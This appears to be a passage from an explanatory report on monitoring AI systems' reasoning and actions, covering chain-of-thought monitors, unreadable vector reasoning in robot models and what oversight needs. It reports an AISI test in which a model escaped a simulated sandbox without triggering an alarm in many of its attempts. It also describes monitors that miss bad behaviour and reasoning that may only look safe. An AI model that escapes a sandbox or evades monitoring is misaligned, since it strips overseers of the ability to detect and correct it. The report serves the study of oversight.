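Relying on the text alone is especially risky. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. A study cited by Trinh and colleagues found that monitors performed far worse when they were the only remaining defence. A monitor's average accuracy can hide this, because most cases also contain other evidence.

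### What developers check now

Developers of agents that use computers commonly have one language model monitor another. According to Taylor and colleagues, the monitor may read the agent's actions, its reasoning or both. Developers have also begun to discuss such monitoring in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed these discussions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

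A monitor that reads only actions has weaknesses too. AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can do. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected version, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's trials, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor didn't read the reasoning, so it's unclear whether reading it would have prevented more escapes. But the result does suggest that developers can't rely on checking actions alone.

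Outsiders often can't read the original reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI provides only summaries, while Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text. Google shows the full reasoning in one of its consoles but gives outside programs only a signed code. A summary can omit hesitation and self-correction, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about publishing raw reasoning, because public scrutiny could lead developers to train models to write reasoning that merely looks safe.

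Trinh and colleagues list several checks for robots: filtering instructions, confirming commands, refusing requests and asking a person for approval. These all apply to the instruction, not to the robot's own reasoning, so they would have missed the edits that made DeepThinkVLA pursue the wrong object.

A service could filter Qwen3-Omni's script before it becomes speech, but this doesn't show that any service does so. There is much less public evidence about how developers check voice, image and robot models than about how they check text agents. The weaknesses described above suggest that these models need checks on both the text and the output. A text filter can stop a sentence before anyone hears it, while an audio or image check can catch what the text doesn't specify.

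### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some robot developers are replacing written reasoning with vectors that people can't read. The model built by Wu, Matsushima and Ota produces up to two "continuous thoughts" before it acts, each encoded as 128 numbers, and uses them to generate 16 actions in four blocks. During training, a slowly updated copy of the model must also predict the right actions from the same numbers. This discourages the model from using an encoding that works only for itself, but the copy is also a neural network, so the encoding may still make no sense to people.

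The approach performed well on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks with changed objects, positions and instructions. The table compares its average success rates with those of π0.5, the model it builds on.

| Test | π0.5 | With continuous thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in new positions | 26.8% | 39.3% |
| Changed tasks | 24.8% | 37.1% |
| All four kinds of change | 58.0% | 64.0% |

On two real robots, the average success rate on subtasks rose by 40.4% and 26.3% relative to π0.5, reaching about 69% and 75%. One of these robots made only ten attempts at each task. The comparisons didn't include a version of the model that reasoned in text, so they don't show that vectors work better than words. Two vectors should at least be faster to produce than a paragraph of text.

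The researchers projected the vectors onto a plot to see what they contained. In one test, a robot was supposed to pick up green socks while people threw various objects into its view. The plotted point barely moved until the socks appeared, then jumped to a different region. It moved again when the robot began to put the socks down. The vectors therefore seem to reflect the target and the stage of the task.

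But the researchers could interpret the plot because they already knew what the robot was doing. If the point moved to an unfamiliar region, a supervisor would know that something had changed but not what the robot was about to do. The supervisor also could not correct a mistake by changing a word.

A second model might translate the vectors into text, as *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests for future systems whose reasoning people can't read. Some developers may be moving toward this, since Wu, Matsushima and Ota cite a 2026 paper on a robot model, Fast-ThinkAct, whose title describes the model's hidden plans as "verbalizable". A fluent translation could still be wrong, so researchers could test it by altering the vectors and checking whether the translation and the robot's movements change in the same way.

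### Early warning, correction and explanation

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide oversight into auditing a system before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A text plan could help with monitoring by warning people early or letting them make a correction, and with investigations by explaining what happened. The text would need to meet different requirements for each use.

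| Requirement | Early warning | Correction | Explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the text must contain | Signs of the danger | The decision that needs changing | Every important cause |
| How the output must relate to it | The text must predict the output | The output must change as the edit specifies | The text must reflect how the model produced the output |
| What the reader must be able to do | Recognise danger quickly | Recognise the mistake and know a better choice | Test the stated reasons against other evidence |
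| Time available | Enough to stop the output | Enough to rewrite the text and produce a new output | Hours or days, if someone has kept the records |

A text plan can give early warning of an action without causing it. In the earlier car example, the camera image leads separately to the word "brake" and to braking. The text would give accurate warnings as long as the two continued to match, but they could stop matching in an unfamiliar situation without any sign in the text. The response to a warning must also work independently of the text, for example by cutting power to the motors, because editing the word "brake" would have no effect on this car. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes monitoring as detection that triggers an automatic safeguard or a human review.

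Correcting a model by rewriting its text requires content sensitivity, and a model's text can be useful for warning but not for correction, or the reverse. People could use AutoVLA's text to spot a wrong turn in advance, but rewriting it would rarely prevent the turn. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's text would have more effect, but that text is a less reliable guide to which side the car will move to.

A text plan can explain a model's output only if it is faithful, and faithfulness is the hardest property to establish. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems people can't monitor undermine accountability. But a plausible text plan could mislead an investigation, for example by attributing a swerve to a pedestrian when the car's speed and recent course had already determined it.

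Investigators would therefore also need the operator to have saved the camera images, the vehicle's recent motion, the random seed and the exact version of the model. They could then rerun the model on that moment with the stated reason changed or the pedestrian removed from the images. If the car still swerved in the same way, they would have good grounds to doubt the explanation in the text.
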